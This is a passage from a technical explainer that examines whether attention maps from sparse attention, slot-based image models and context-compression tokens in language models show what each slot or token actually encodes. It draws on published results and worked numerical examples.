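Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced a replacement for the softmax that can give a weight of exactly zero. Let z be the list of scores and let p range over all lists of non-negative weights that sum to one. Sparsemax picks the p closest to z:

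$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p-z\rVert^2$$

The solution is simple to compute. Subtract a threshold τ from every score, replace negative results with zero, and choose τ so that the remaining weights sum to one. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) writes the softmax as an optimisation problem too, which makes the difference easier to see:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)=\arg\max_{p}\ \bigl[\,p\cdot z+H(p)\,\bigr]$$

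Here H is the entropy defined above. The softmax balances high scores against a bonus for spreading the weight, so the rule for computing attention always affects how sparse a map looks, even when nobody has tried to make it sparse.

Fusedmax, which Niculae and Blondel introduced in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017), goes a step further and adds a charge for every change in weight between neighbours:

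$$\mathrm{fusedmax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\ \tfrac12\lVert p-z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i}\lvert p_{i+1}-p_i\rvert$$

The number λ sets the size of the charge. Moving from one character to the next costs nothing if both have the same weight, so the cheapest solutions tend to be flat bands. Here are invented scores from one slot to four neighbouring characters, with the weights that each rule gives:

| Character | Score | Softmax | Sparsemax | Fusedmax, λ = 0.5 |
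| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective number of characters | | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Sparsemax gives no weight to character 2, which matches the slot poorly. Fusedmax fills this gap by giving character 2 the same weight as character 1, even though character 2 has a far lower score. On an attention map, the slot would then appear to encode a three-letter unit.

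The fusedmax map accurately shows where the slot gathered its input, because the model averages the values of those three characters in equal shares. But the penalty makes such a band likely whether or not the characters form a meaningful unit, so the band is weak evidence of one. Its edges are more informative, since the penalty doesn't specify where a band must begin or end. If the edges consistently fell between stems and endings, and did so more often than the edges of equal-length chunks, the model would have learned something about words.

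Sparsemax weights are clearly easier to interpret in one respect, because a weight of exactly zero means that the value at that position added nothing to the sum. With softmax, a position with a small weight may still contribute a lot if its value is large. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Martins and Astudillo found that sparsemax performed about as well as softmax and produced more compact attention.

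Rewarding contiguity can help as well. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) tested TVMAX, an attention rule that favours connected regions of an image, on answering questions about pictures. TVMAX was more accurate than sparsemax, and its maps were closer than those of softmax or sparsemax to human attention, recorded as people unblurred the parts of a picture they needed. Connected regions evidently suit the task, but people probably unblur connected regions too, which gives a rule that favours them an advantage in the comparison. Agreement with people also tests whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

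A built-in preference can also be in the loss, where it is less visible than a term in the attention rule. When Nawrot and colleagues let their model learn its own boundaries, they had to add a term to the loss to stop it from putting a boundary after every character. The term includes an expected rate of boundaries, which they set to 0.2 for English and 0.37 for Finnish, giving segments of about 5 and 2.7 characters. If the English segments turn out to be roughly as long as English words, the chosen rate largely explains it.

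The character model provides evidence of intermediate strength. Its sparse rows are better evidence than sparsemax rows would be, because nothing in its training directly rewarded sparsity, but its gates favoured fewer slots and therefore longer spans.

### Does sparsity make a model easier to interpret?

In *Is Sparse Attention More Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the few non-zero weights in sparse attention identify the inputs that influenced the model. They might not, because attention usually operates on internal vectors, each of which may already contain information from other positions. On three text classification tasks, the researchers found only a weak relationship between an input and the internal vector at the same position, with or without sparse attention. They also found no other plausible way to get from sparse attention to a small set of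 influential inputs, and concluded that sparsity might even make attention less suitable for understanding the model.

More recently, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) had better results with a different kind of sparsity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models with most parameters set to zero. Parameters are also called weights, but they stay fixed after training, while attention weights change with every input. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks on Python code, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. What remained was roughly 16 times smaller than what remained of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and was cut down the same way. However, making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable.

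An example from Gao and colleagues shows that attention can be very diffuse and still have a clear function. To close a nested list in Python, a model has to keep track of how many brackets are open. One of the model's attention heads gives nearly equal weight to everything so far, so its effective number of positions is close to the length of the text. A map of this head would look empty. But the value it averages is a signal that is active at every opening bracket, so the average indicates how deeply nested the list is. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list should dilute the average and cause errors, and the model did fail on longer lists when they tested it. They could work this out because they knew what the values contained, which an attention map doesn't show.

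Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single parameters on a larger scale. They set one parameter to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the parameter matters. A rule might pick out words such as "called" and "shouted". They accepted a rule only if restoring the parameter just where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions, because a rule that applied everywhere wouldn't explain when the parameter matters.

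The percentages of non-zero parameters that passed depended heavily on how strict the check was:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

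The two models trained on stories give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. Between them, sparsity raised the share of parameters with a reliable description from 1.5% to 9.6%. But most of the non-zero parameters in the sparse models had no short description that held up. In Pythia-70m, 12% of the parameters seemed to have one when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked it on the text that had suggested it. The share fell to 5% on new text, and almost no parameters passed reliably across ten new texts. A label such as "slot 2 encodes verb endings", read off a handful of maps, has had at most the first of these checks.

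## Do attention masks in image models show which object a slot encodes?

With photographs, a program can compare the model's grouping with outlines people drew by hand. If the two match closely, the model has put the dog's patches together in one slot. But the same grouping can score well or poorly depending on which metric and which of the model's masks researchers use.

### From a map to a mask

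As with characters, the usual rule gives each patch to its strongest slot. Moon and Heo (2026), in *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning*, use this rule, which for a single image is

$$\hat{s}_p=\arg\max_{s} A_{p,s}$$

where A with subscripts p and s is the weight between patch p and slot s. The patches that go to slot 4 form slot 4's mask.

The rule ignores how small a slot's lead over the other slots is at each patch. The masks are also coarse. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* divides a photograph into as few as 14 by 14 patches for its model, DINOSAUR, and enlarges the masks to the size of the photograph before scoring them.

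One common score is the *adjusted Rand index*, or ARI, which compares two groupings pair by pair. The model and the hand-drawn outlines agree about two pixels if both put them in the same group or both put them in different groups. The Rand index R is the share of pairs on which they agree. As *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) explains, the adjustment gives a random grouping an expected score of 0:

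$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{R-\mathbb{E}[R]}{1-\mathbb{E}[R]}$$

Researchers usually leave out the background and call the result FG-ARI, for "foreground".

The other common score is *mean best overlap*, or mBO. The overlap of a mask with an object is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For each labelled object, researchers take the mask with the largest overlap, then average over objects. (A stricter version, mIoU, uses Hungarian matching, so that one mask can't count for two objects.)

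Here is an invented image of 16 patches, where the dog covers four, a ball covers four and the background covers eight:

| What the slots do | FG-ARI | mBO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the dog, ball and background exactly | 1 | 1 |
| Separate the dog from the ball, but each mask also takes half the background | 1 | 0.50 |
| Split the dog between two slots, with the rest exact | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Put the whole image in one slot | 0 | 0.25 |

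*SPOT* (Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues, 2023) relies mainly on overlap because, as the second row shows, FG-ARI can be perfect even when the masks fit the objects badly.

Kakogeorgiou and colleagues write that FG-ARI promotes splitting objects, while *When Slots Compete* describes it as favouring masks that lump objects together. Working through the formula suggests that both can be right. In the table, splitting the dog lowers FG-ARI much less than lumping everything together does. But if an image has only one labelled object, FG-ARI is 1 when one slot covers the object and 0 when two slots share it, however small the second slot's share.

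PASCAL VOC is a standard set of photographs, many of which show a single large object. On this dataset, DINOSAUR had a higher FG-ARI with four slots than with six (29.6 against 24.8, where 100 is perfect) but a much lower mBO (34.2 against 44.0). Which number of slots looks better therefore depends on the score.

### One model, two masks

Many slot models produce one mask from the slot module and another from the decoder. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues scored both on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, under several ways of training the same kind of model:

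| Training | mBO, slot-module mask | mBO, decoder mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction only | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| With self-training | 33.2 | 30.1 |
| With self-training and varied patch order | 33.7 | 34.7 |

In self-training, a second model learns to reconstruct the image, and its slot module also has to reproduce the first model's decoder masks. The slot-module masks improved by 2.7 points, but the decoder masks got worse by 2.2. Someone who looked only at the decoder masks would have concluded that the slots had become worse at separating objects.

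Kakogeorgiou and colleagues suspect that the decoder had learned to make little use of the slots. It reconstructs the patches one after another and receives the correct earlier patches as input, so it can partly predict the next patch from those, as a text decoder can predict "se" after "hou". They measured how strongly the reconstruction error at each patch affected the slots during training. The effect was much larger for the first row and column than for later patches, which the decoder could partly predict from their neighbours. To fix this, they varied the order among nine fixed sequences so that no patch always came late, and both masks improved.

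The crossover in the table suggests that a decoder mask doesn't reliably show which patches a slot has bound to. However, self-training in this experiment optimises the slot-module mask directly, so that mask's higher score could come from better masks without equally better slot vectors.

The two masks also tend to be wrong in different places. Moon and Heo describe the encoder-side masks of video models as sharp but noisy, and the decoder masks as coherent but blurred at the edges. *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026) attributes the blur to the training objective. When the exact position of an edge is uncertain, the decoder minimises its squared error by predicting an average of the possibilities, which smooths the edge.

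Moon and Heo used ARI to measure how well the encoder and decoder masks agreed. Agreement was 73.0 for SlotContrast, an existing model, and 77.6 for a method that pushes the masks to agree at every patch. It reached 85.7 for their own method, which uses the encoder to correct the decoder at edges and the decoder to correct the encoder inside objects. They argue that forcing agreement everywhere spreads each mask's errors to the other, so agreement between two masks doesn't mean either is right.

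An encoder-side mask can also be too small, as often happened in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*. If the mask covers a quarter of the dog and nothing else, its overlap with the dog is only 0.25, even if the decoder can recover the dog's full outline from the slot. A low encoder-side score can therefore understate what the slot encodes.

The type of decoder also affects what counts as one "object". The DINOSAUR paper compared a simple decoder, which processes each slot separately, with a Transformer decoder, which uses all the slots together. On COCO, the Transformer decoder's masks overlapped better with outlines of individual objects, scoring 31.6 against 27.7. The gap was much larger, 39.7 against 30.9, when the outlines marked kinds of object, because this decoder tends to put related objects in the same slot. If one slot covers two people, the question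 of which person it encodes has no good answer.

A powerful decoder can also make most of the slots redundant. In one version of DINOSAUR with 784 patches per image, the model used only one or two slots for the whole picture, and its mBO on COCO was 16.6. When the decoder reconstructed a coarser grid of 196 patches, the score rose to 32.0. The researchers attribute the failure to the decoder's high capacity, which let it reconstruct the image from only a few slots.

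### The encoder layer matters

An image encoder processes the patches in a stack of layers, and DINOSAUR gives its slot module the features from the last one. Bock and colleagues use several layers instead. Each layer has its own slots and masks, so the masks can differ from layer to layer. The model reorders the slots so that they correspond across layers, adds the masks of neighbouring layers in pairs, and takes a weighted sum:

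$$A_{\text{fused}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M-1} w_m\,(A_m+A_{m+1})$$

Here M is the number of layers and the weights w add up to one. In the version with self-training, the model learns these weights.

With three layers and equal weights, the middle layer counts twice as much as each of the others because it belongs to both pairs. Suppose that, for one patch, slot A has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 in the three layers, and slot B has 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. Slot A is stronger in two layers, but the fused weights are 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B, so the patch goes to B. The fused mask alone doesn't show that two of the three layers would have assigned the patch to A.

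Some of the grouping may already be present in the encoder's features before any slot competes for them. The DINOSAUR paper tested this by applying k-means clustering to features from the pretrained encoder. On MOVi-E, a set of rendered scenes with 11 to 23 objects, k-means with 11 groups had an mBO of 35.2, compared with 32.7 for the paper's best slot model with 11 slots. The slot model scored much higher on FG-ARI (79.3 against 50.1) and also had the better mBO when both methods used 24 groups. A respectable mBO alone is therefore weak evidence that the slots have learned to find objects.

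### How competition forms clusters

To find out how much of the grouping comes from competition, *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (2026) removes nearly everything else from Slot Attention. The analysis treats the slots as interacting particles. It drops the learned maps, the recurrent network and the small network after it, so that each slot simply moves to the weighted mean of the inputs:

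$$s_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\, s_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\, s_m\cdot x_j}}$$

The number β controls how sharply the slots compete for an input.

A small invented example shows how the slots separate. Half the inputs are at +1 on a line and half are at −1, β is 4, and two slots start at 0.1 and 0.3. After one round the slots are at −0.38 and 0.38, after two they are at −0.91 and 0.91, and after three they are almost exactly at −1 and 1. The second slot starts slightly closer to +1, so it gets a larger share of the inputs there and moves toward them. This leaves the first slot with a larger share of the inputs at −1.

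Weak competition makes the slots converge instead. While the slots are close together, each round multiplies the distance between them by about β. If β is below 1, both slots move toward 0, the average of all the inputs, where they share every input equally. Two slots that start at exactly the same point never separate, whatever the value of β.

The simplified model has no parameters to train, so any grouping it finds must come from the competition, the starting positions and the input features. It clusters similar features, and whether those clusters match objects depends on the features. Locatello and colleagues saw a large drop in performance on CLEVR6 when they reduced their module to something close to soft k-means. A model with pretrained features might lose less, since the k-means result on MOVi-E suggests that such features can already be similar within an object.

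### When several slots follow the same thing

Competition doesn't guarantee one slot per object. *When Slots Compete* looks for slots that share an object by computing a soft version of overlap between their maps, p and q:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(p,q)=\frac{\sum_n p_nq_n}{\sum_n (p_n+q_n-p_nq_n)}$$

Two slots' weights at a patch can't add up to more than one, so this score can't exceed 1/3. It reaches 1/3 when both slots have a weight of 0.5 at every patch. A score of 0.3 therefore means nearly complete overlap. The method estimates its threshold for merging two slots from the scores in training.

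Merging replaces the two vectors with an average weighted by each slot's total attention. On PASCAL VOC, this raised mBO for object classes from 51.2 to 55.3. Switching off surplus slots without merging them left the score at 51.2, so having fewer slots doesn't explain the gain. In one photograph of a dog, a classifier applied to the slot gave "sheep" a probability of 44% and "dog" only 18%. After merging, the attention map covered more of the dog, and the probability of "dog" rose to 67%. When an object is spread over several slots, picking the slot with the best mask may leave out much of what the model has stored about the object.

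A more basic failure arises when sources overlap at every position. When two people talk at once, nearly every moment of the recording may contain both voices. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) defines *slot collapse* as two or more active slots concentrating their attention on the same component of an input with at least two sources.

Competition helps in photographs because a slot that loses one patch can move to another, which often shows a different object. If one strong source dominates every token (here, an input position), moving to another token doesn't bring the slot to another source. Training may not correct this, because of how the attention weight α of slot s on token ℓ responds to a change in the slot's query q:

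$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{s\ell}}{\partial q_s}\propto \alpha_{s\ell}(1-\alpha_{s\ell})\,k_\ell$$

The token's key, k, is the same for every slot, so slots that attend to the same tokens have gradients that point in the same direction. These gradients do little to make the slots differ.

The study measures collapse in two ways. On synthetic data, it calculates the share of multi-source inputs on which at least two active slots have their largest weight at the same token. On data for LISA, a planned gravitational-wave detector in space, it finds the highest cosine similarity between any two active slots' full attention maps for each input, then averages these values over inputs. A similarity of 1 means that the two maps are proportional.

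The two measures can give different results. Suppose one slot has weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 over three tokens, and another has weights of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 over the same tokens. Their largest weights are at different tokens, so the first measure detects no collapse, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. Since both slots average the same values in nearly the same proportions, they receive almost the same information.

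Low overlap is less informative in such data because two slots can attend to entirely different tokens while following the same strong source. Both measures compare maps, but the definition concerns sources. This problem mostly doesn't arise in photographs, where a typical patch shows only one or two surfaces, though a shop window that reflects the street would be a harder case.

### Does a slot with a good mask hold a good description?

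A good mask shows that the model groups an object's positions consistently, but testing what a slot's vector contains requires using the vector itself. Singh, Wu and Ahn (2022) make this point about their model, STEVE, in *Simple Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning for Complex and Naturalistic Videos*. They froze STEVE's slots and trained a new decoder to rebuild each video frame from them. The new decoder's masks separated objects better than those of earlier models on every dataset with complex textures. Because this decoder received only the slots, the vectors must have held information about where the objects were.

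An attention mask can show where an object is without showing what else the slot encodes about it. In the comparison that Kakogeorgiou and colleagues published, SPOT had clearly better masks on COCO than StableLSD, with an mBO of 35.0 against 30.4. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, connected the slots of several image models, including these two, to language models and tested them on five sets of questions about pictures. StableLSD did slightly better than SPOT on all five sets, with either of two language models. On the VQAv2 questions, with the smaller language model, it scored 62.1% against 60.9%, while random noise in place of an image scored 44.7%. The ranking by masks didn't predict the ranking by answers, but the comparison is imprecise because the gaps in the answers are small and the question test used a retrained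 copy of StableLSD.

Separate scores for masks and answers can also hide a mismatch between them. A model might have a perfect mask for the dog in slot 4 but answer a question about the dog from slot 2. The same researchers therefore propose a combined score. For each correct answer, it uses gradients to find the slots the answer was most sensitive to, then measures how well those slots' masks cover the objects in the question. Wrong answers score zero, and a right answer from a slot with the wrong mask scores low.

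Even a slot with the right mask can encode more than the object. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested this with FT-DINOSAUR, a later version of DINOSAUR. For each object in COCO, it selected the slot whose decoder mask best covered the object and used that slot's vector to retrieve the object from a collection. Removing the object's surroundings from the image reduced retrieval accuracy to 42.5% of its original level.

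Averaging the encoder's features inside a mask, without any slots, retained even less, 33.0%. But the slots retained more only because their accuracy with the full image was lower, 11.5 percentage points below that of the simple average. With the object alone, the two methods tied. The slots made less use of the surroundings but didn't describe the object any better. A search using the slot for a dog on a beach would probably still match images partly by the beach, even if the slot's mask followed the dog's outline exactly.

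## Do attention maps show what the compressed tokens of a language model encode?

Attention maps show roughly where a language model's compression tokens gather information, but they are a poor guide to what each token encodes. Image slots compete for patches, which pushes their maps apart. Compression tokens usually don't compete, so several of them can attend to the same words. Few studies have tested whether tokens that do so also encode the same information.

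### How a model compresses its context

A language model reads text as tokens (word pieces), and every token it keeps in its context uses memory and time. To save both, researchers replace a long text with a few vectors that needn't correspond to any words. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an overview of such methods, describes the founding idea as appending a few extra tokens to a prompt and passing the prompt's information through them.

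Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, built a much-studied version, known as ICAE. It uses one language model as both encoder and decoder:

1. The encoder reads up to 512 tokens of text, followed by 128 compression tokens. Each compression token has its own learned starting vector, which is the same for every text.
2. In every layer, the compression tokens attend to the text and to the compression tokens before them.
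3. The encoder's final outputs at those 128 positions are the compressed text.
4. The decoder, which is the original language model without any changes, receives these 128 vectors in place of the text.

Training changes only the starting vectors and a small add-on to the encoder, which together come to about 1% of the model's parameters. The compressed vectors have to let the decoder do two things, reproduce the text c and continue it with the words o that came next. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Position IDs Matter*, combine the two aims in one loss, where m stands for all the compressed vectors:

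$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha\log P(c\mid m)-(1-\alpha)\log P(o\mid m)$$

They set α to 0.5. A second stage trains the encoder to produce vectors that the decoder can use to answer questions and follow instructions.

Ge and colleagues restored ordinary 512-token texts almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.3. (BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and 100 means they are identical.) For random tokens, the score was 0.2. The decoder evidently predicts much of the text from language patterns it has already learned, so the compressed vectors can leave out whatever it would predict anyway. Its mistakes also suggest this. In one passage, it restored "The results prove" as "The experimental evidence proves". An attention map might show that a compression token attended to the original phrase, but not whether the token kept the wording or only the gist.

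Each compression token uses the ordinary softmax, and some of its attention weight goes to other compression tokens. A plot of only the text positions omits that weight. Attention between compression tokens seems to matter. When *No Mean Feat* (2025) let them attend to each other in both directions instead of only backwards, results improved in most settings, in some by more than 11 F1 points.

A single plot of a compression token's attention also has to select from its maps or average them. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model that Ge and colleagues used has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every compression token has 1,024 maps.

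### Do similar maps mean redundant tokens?

*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) examined ICAE's encoder-side attention map in the last layer, averaged over heads, on 1,000 samples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The attention distributions of different compression tokens were highly correlated. The researchers inferred that the tokens are redundant and attributed this to the lack of any mechanism for dividing the text among them.

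They used two measures of similarity, which are easiest to see on a small invented map with three compression tokens:

| Position | Token A | Token B | Token C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One measure is the Pearson correlation, which asks whether two columns are above and below their averages at the same positions:

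$$r_{AB}=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

For tokens A and B it is 0.90, and for A and C it is −0.90.

The other measure uses singular values and can take in all the columns at once. Any table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each of which is one profile over the positions, scaled up or down for each token. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns. A table with only columns A and B has singular values of 0.83 and 0.10, so a single profile reproduces nearly all of it. With A and C they are 0.71 and 0.44, so both patterns are needed to reproduce the table well. The *effective rank* converts the singular values into a count of patterns. A common definition divides them by their total and then applies the entropy formula for the effective number of slots, which gives 1.4 for A and B and 1.9 for A and C.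 When the columns are as alike as those in ICAE's map, only a few singular values can be large, even with 128 columns.

A single shared position can produce a high correlation, though. Suppose two tokens attend to a text of 100 positions, and both put half their weight on the first one. Token A spreads the other half evenly over positions 2 to 6, and token B over positions 7 to 11. They share only the first position, yet the correlation between their weights is 0.83. If that position carries no useful information, the two tokens have gathered entirely different material.

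Averaging attention maps over heads can also hide differences between tokens. In a model with two heads, token A might attend to word 1 with the first head and word 2 with the second, while token B does the reverse. Their averaged maps would be identical. But each head has its own value vectors, so if the first head passes on a word's topic and the second its grammar, A gets the topic of word 1 and the grammar of word 2, while B gets the topic of word 2 and the grammar of word 1.

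Within a single head, two tokens with identical attention weights receive the same weighted sum of value vectors, but tokens with similar weights may receive different sums if some of the value vectors are very large.

A compression token also keeps much of the information it gathered in earlier layers, so the last layer's attention map shows only the end of the process. *Efficient Vision-Language Models by Summarizing Visual Tokens into Compact Registers* (2024) describes a model whose compression tokens, called registers, attend little to the image in the first two layers. They gather most of their information in the third, just before the model discards the image tokens. The layers with the largest attention weights are not necessarily the important ones, as Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* when they compressed text into a single vector.

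Most of ICAE's 128 compression tokens apparently weren't redundant. If they were, a model with fewer of them should do nearly as well. Ge and colleagues trained versions with 128, 64 and 32 compression tokens. On texts of about 500 tokens, the 128-token version still had a BLEU score above 95, but the other two scored much worse.

That result may not hold for every ICAE. When Zhao and colleagues trained their own versions, with 102 compression tokens for every 510 tokens of text, BLEU was only 31.80 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 49.08 with an 8-billion one. They used a slightly higher compression ratio and tested on texts that span several chunks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but some of the tokens could well be wasted in models that restore text this badly. The redundancy that *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* infers may therefore be real in the model it analysed but not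 general to ICAE. Deleting one token of a highly correlated pair would test for redundancy more directly than any attention map, because performance should barely change if the pair is redundant.

### Dividing the text with a transport plan

*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* proposes a compressor that centrally assigns information to slots. The compressor first combines each text token's vectors from different layers into one vector, a *token anchor*. It then computes a table Π, whose (t, k) entry is the amount of information that anchor t sends to slot k.

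The table is the solution to an optimal transport problem, a kind of problem that originally concerned moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest cost. Here every anchor has a limited amount to send, every slot has a limited amount of room, and a utility U measures how worthwhile each route is. In its basic form, the problem is

$$\max_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{t,k}U_{tk}\Pi_{tk}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k\Pi_{tk}=a_t,\qquad \sum_t\Pi_{tk}=b_k$$

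where a is what each anchor sends and b is what each slot receives.

For example, take two anchors that each send 0.5 and two slots that each receive 0.5, with these invented utilities:

| | Slot A | Slot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Anchor 2 | 3 | 1 |

With ordinary attention (treating the utilities as scores), both slots would attend mainly to anchor 1. With the competition rule from Slot Attention, slot A would get most of the weight from both anchors (0.73 and 0.88). The transport plan sends anchor 1 to slot B and anchor 2 to slot A because this pairing has a higher total utility (4 + 3) than the reverse (5 + 1). Slot A gets none of anchor 1, even though anchor 1 suits it better than slot B. A map of the plan accurately shows what each slot received, but a reader who took it as a record of the best matches would wrongly conclude that anchor 2 suits slot A better than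 anchor 1 does.

To test the plan, the researchers replaced it with window attention, where each slot draws on a local stretch of the text. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 52.34% to 47.69%, and the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 66.55 to 61.94. Window attention also gives slots different parts of the text, so keeping the slots apart can't be the plan's whole benefit. Letting the model decide how much of each part to keep and where to put it also seems to help.

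But this compares two ways of dividing the text. It doesn't test whether dividing the text is better than letting every slot attend freely, which is what the diagnosis of ICAE was about. Outperforming ICAE overall wouldn't show that either, because the new compressor also combines information across layers differently.

### Local and diffuse patterns

Some compressors produce attention maps with a clear diagonal, where the first compression token attends to the start of the text, the next one to the words after that, and so on. This pattern could be a sign of good compression, and the best evidence for that is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

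A language model knows where a token is from a number, its position ID, and attention tends to favour tokens with nearby IDs. In ICAE, the text has IDs 0 to 509 and the compression tokens have 510 to 611, so most of the text is far away from all of them. Zhao and colleagues numbered the text from 1 to 510 and gave the compression tokens the IDs 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 508, so that each was in the middle of five text tokens. In a further step, they also made the decoder's position IDs follow the order of the original text. They did the same with 500xCompressor, a relative of ICAE that gives the decoder the compression tokens' keys and values instead of their final outputs. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter models, where F1 is for answering questions from unfamiliar datasets:

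| Model and position IDs | BLEU | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICAE, default | 31.80 | 39.95 |
| ICAE, compression tokens spread through the text | 72.35 | 43.67 |
| ICAE, spread and with new decoder IDs | 95.98 | 43.87 |
| 500xCompressor, default | 93.73 | 45.76 |
| 500xCompressor, spread | 95.86 | 46.83 |
| 500xCompressor, spread and with new decoder IDs | 98.50 | 48.03 |

The attention maps changed as well. In a 3-billion-parameter ICAE with default IDs, the compression tokens attended only to each other in the second layer. By the last layer they attended to the text, but without a clear pattern. With the spread-out IDs, the maps had a diagonal in both layers.

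Zhao and colleagues intervened on the positions, and both the maps and the scores changed. I would still be cautious about attributing the change in scores to the diagonal itself.

The change to the decoder's IDs raised ICAE's BLEU by another 24 points, but it affects how the decoder reads the compressed vectors, not where the compression tokens sit in the text. 500xCompressor also restored text well with the default IDs, so good compression doesn't require placing compression tokens close to the words they compress. In a model that compresses images, Zhao and colleagues saw no significant gain from close placement at a compression ratio of 288. They reason that even coverage suits a task where every token is equally important, whereas a model with very little room has to focus on the most important tokens.

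*Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025) also produces a diagonal, using a different method called SAC. SAC selects some of the text's own tokens as compression tokens instead of appending new ones, and it lets all tokens attend in both directions. Its attention map has a clear diagonal at a compression ratio of 5. At higher ratios the map stays focused, while the map for Zhao and colleagues' position IDs becomes diffuse.

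The link between this pattern and SAC's performance is only observational. The ablations vary the direction of attention, the choice of anchors, the learned vector that marks them and the training objective, and any of these could affect performance without changing how local attention is. The diagonal is also less surprising in SAC than in ICAE, because each compression token starts as a word at a particular place in the text.

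Other designs impose locality by rule. *UniGist* (2025) describes a common layout with one compression token after every r tokens of text, where r is the compression ratio. In *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025), compression tokens can attend only to text in their own sentence and to earlier compression tokens. This rule guarantees a map with one band per sentence, even before training.

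Even when the layout ties a compression token to a particular snippet, the token may not retain the snippet's words. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, placed compression tokens at regular intervals and trained a separate decoder to recover each token's own snippet. The decoder got 77.3% of the text tokens right when each compression token covered four of them, and 10.0% when each covered 32. Some of the missing detail may be in other compression tokens, but knowing which snippet belongs to a token is not enough to tell how much of the snippet can be recovered from it.

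### What happens when researchers delete the tokens?

Models that answer questions about pictures often turn each picture into hundreds of tokens, so researchers compress these as well. The attention maps published for the compressed tokens can leave out most of the picture. *Hybrid Token Compression for Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares its own compression token with that of an earlier model, VoCo-LLaMA. Its own token attends mostly to four tokens that summarise the picture's meaning, while VoCo-LLaMA's attends more evenly to the image patches. The plots cover 16 test samples and only the first 12 of 576 patches. If the patches form a 24-by-24 grid in reading order, those 12 are half of the top row, and a token that attends evenly to them could have almost any pattern of attention over the rest of the picture.

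Two other studies plotted attention maps and also removed compression tokens to measure the drop in performance. In *Fwd2Bot* (2025), a language model condenses an image into 32 summary tokens and then answers the question from those tokens. Masking the first eight tokens reduced performance by 10%, and earlier tokens generally mattered more than later ones.

The decoder-side map only partly agrees with the deletion test. While writing its answer, the model gave higher weights to the early summary tokens, as the deletion test would suggest, but also to the last ones, so ranking the tokens by attention would have overrated the last ones. They may have received more weight because they are next to the question, and attention tends to favour nearby positions.

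*VisCo* (2026) uses 36 compression tokens and plots the encoder-side attention map. The first four tokens attend densely to the main objects in the picture, while the last four attend much more sparsely and tend to focus on the background and local details. Removing the first 18 tokens reduced performance far more than removing the last 18. This fits the map if most of the test questions are about the main objects.

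The match is loose, however, because the maps describe eight tokens and each deletion removes 18. The result could also have an explanation unrelated to objects. If later tokens can attend to earlier ones during encoding, as in ICAE, they could leave out what the earlier ones already hold, and the early tokens would matter more whatever they encoded. To separate these explanations, the researchers could remove only the first four tokens in one test and only the last four in another, and score questions about main objects separately from questions about the background. If the maps show what the tokens encode, the first deletion should mainly affect answers about the objects, and the second answers about the background.

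## Why can a slot contain something its attention map does not show?

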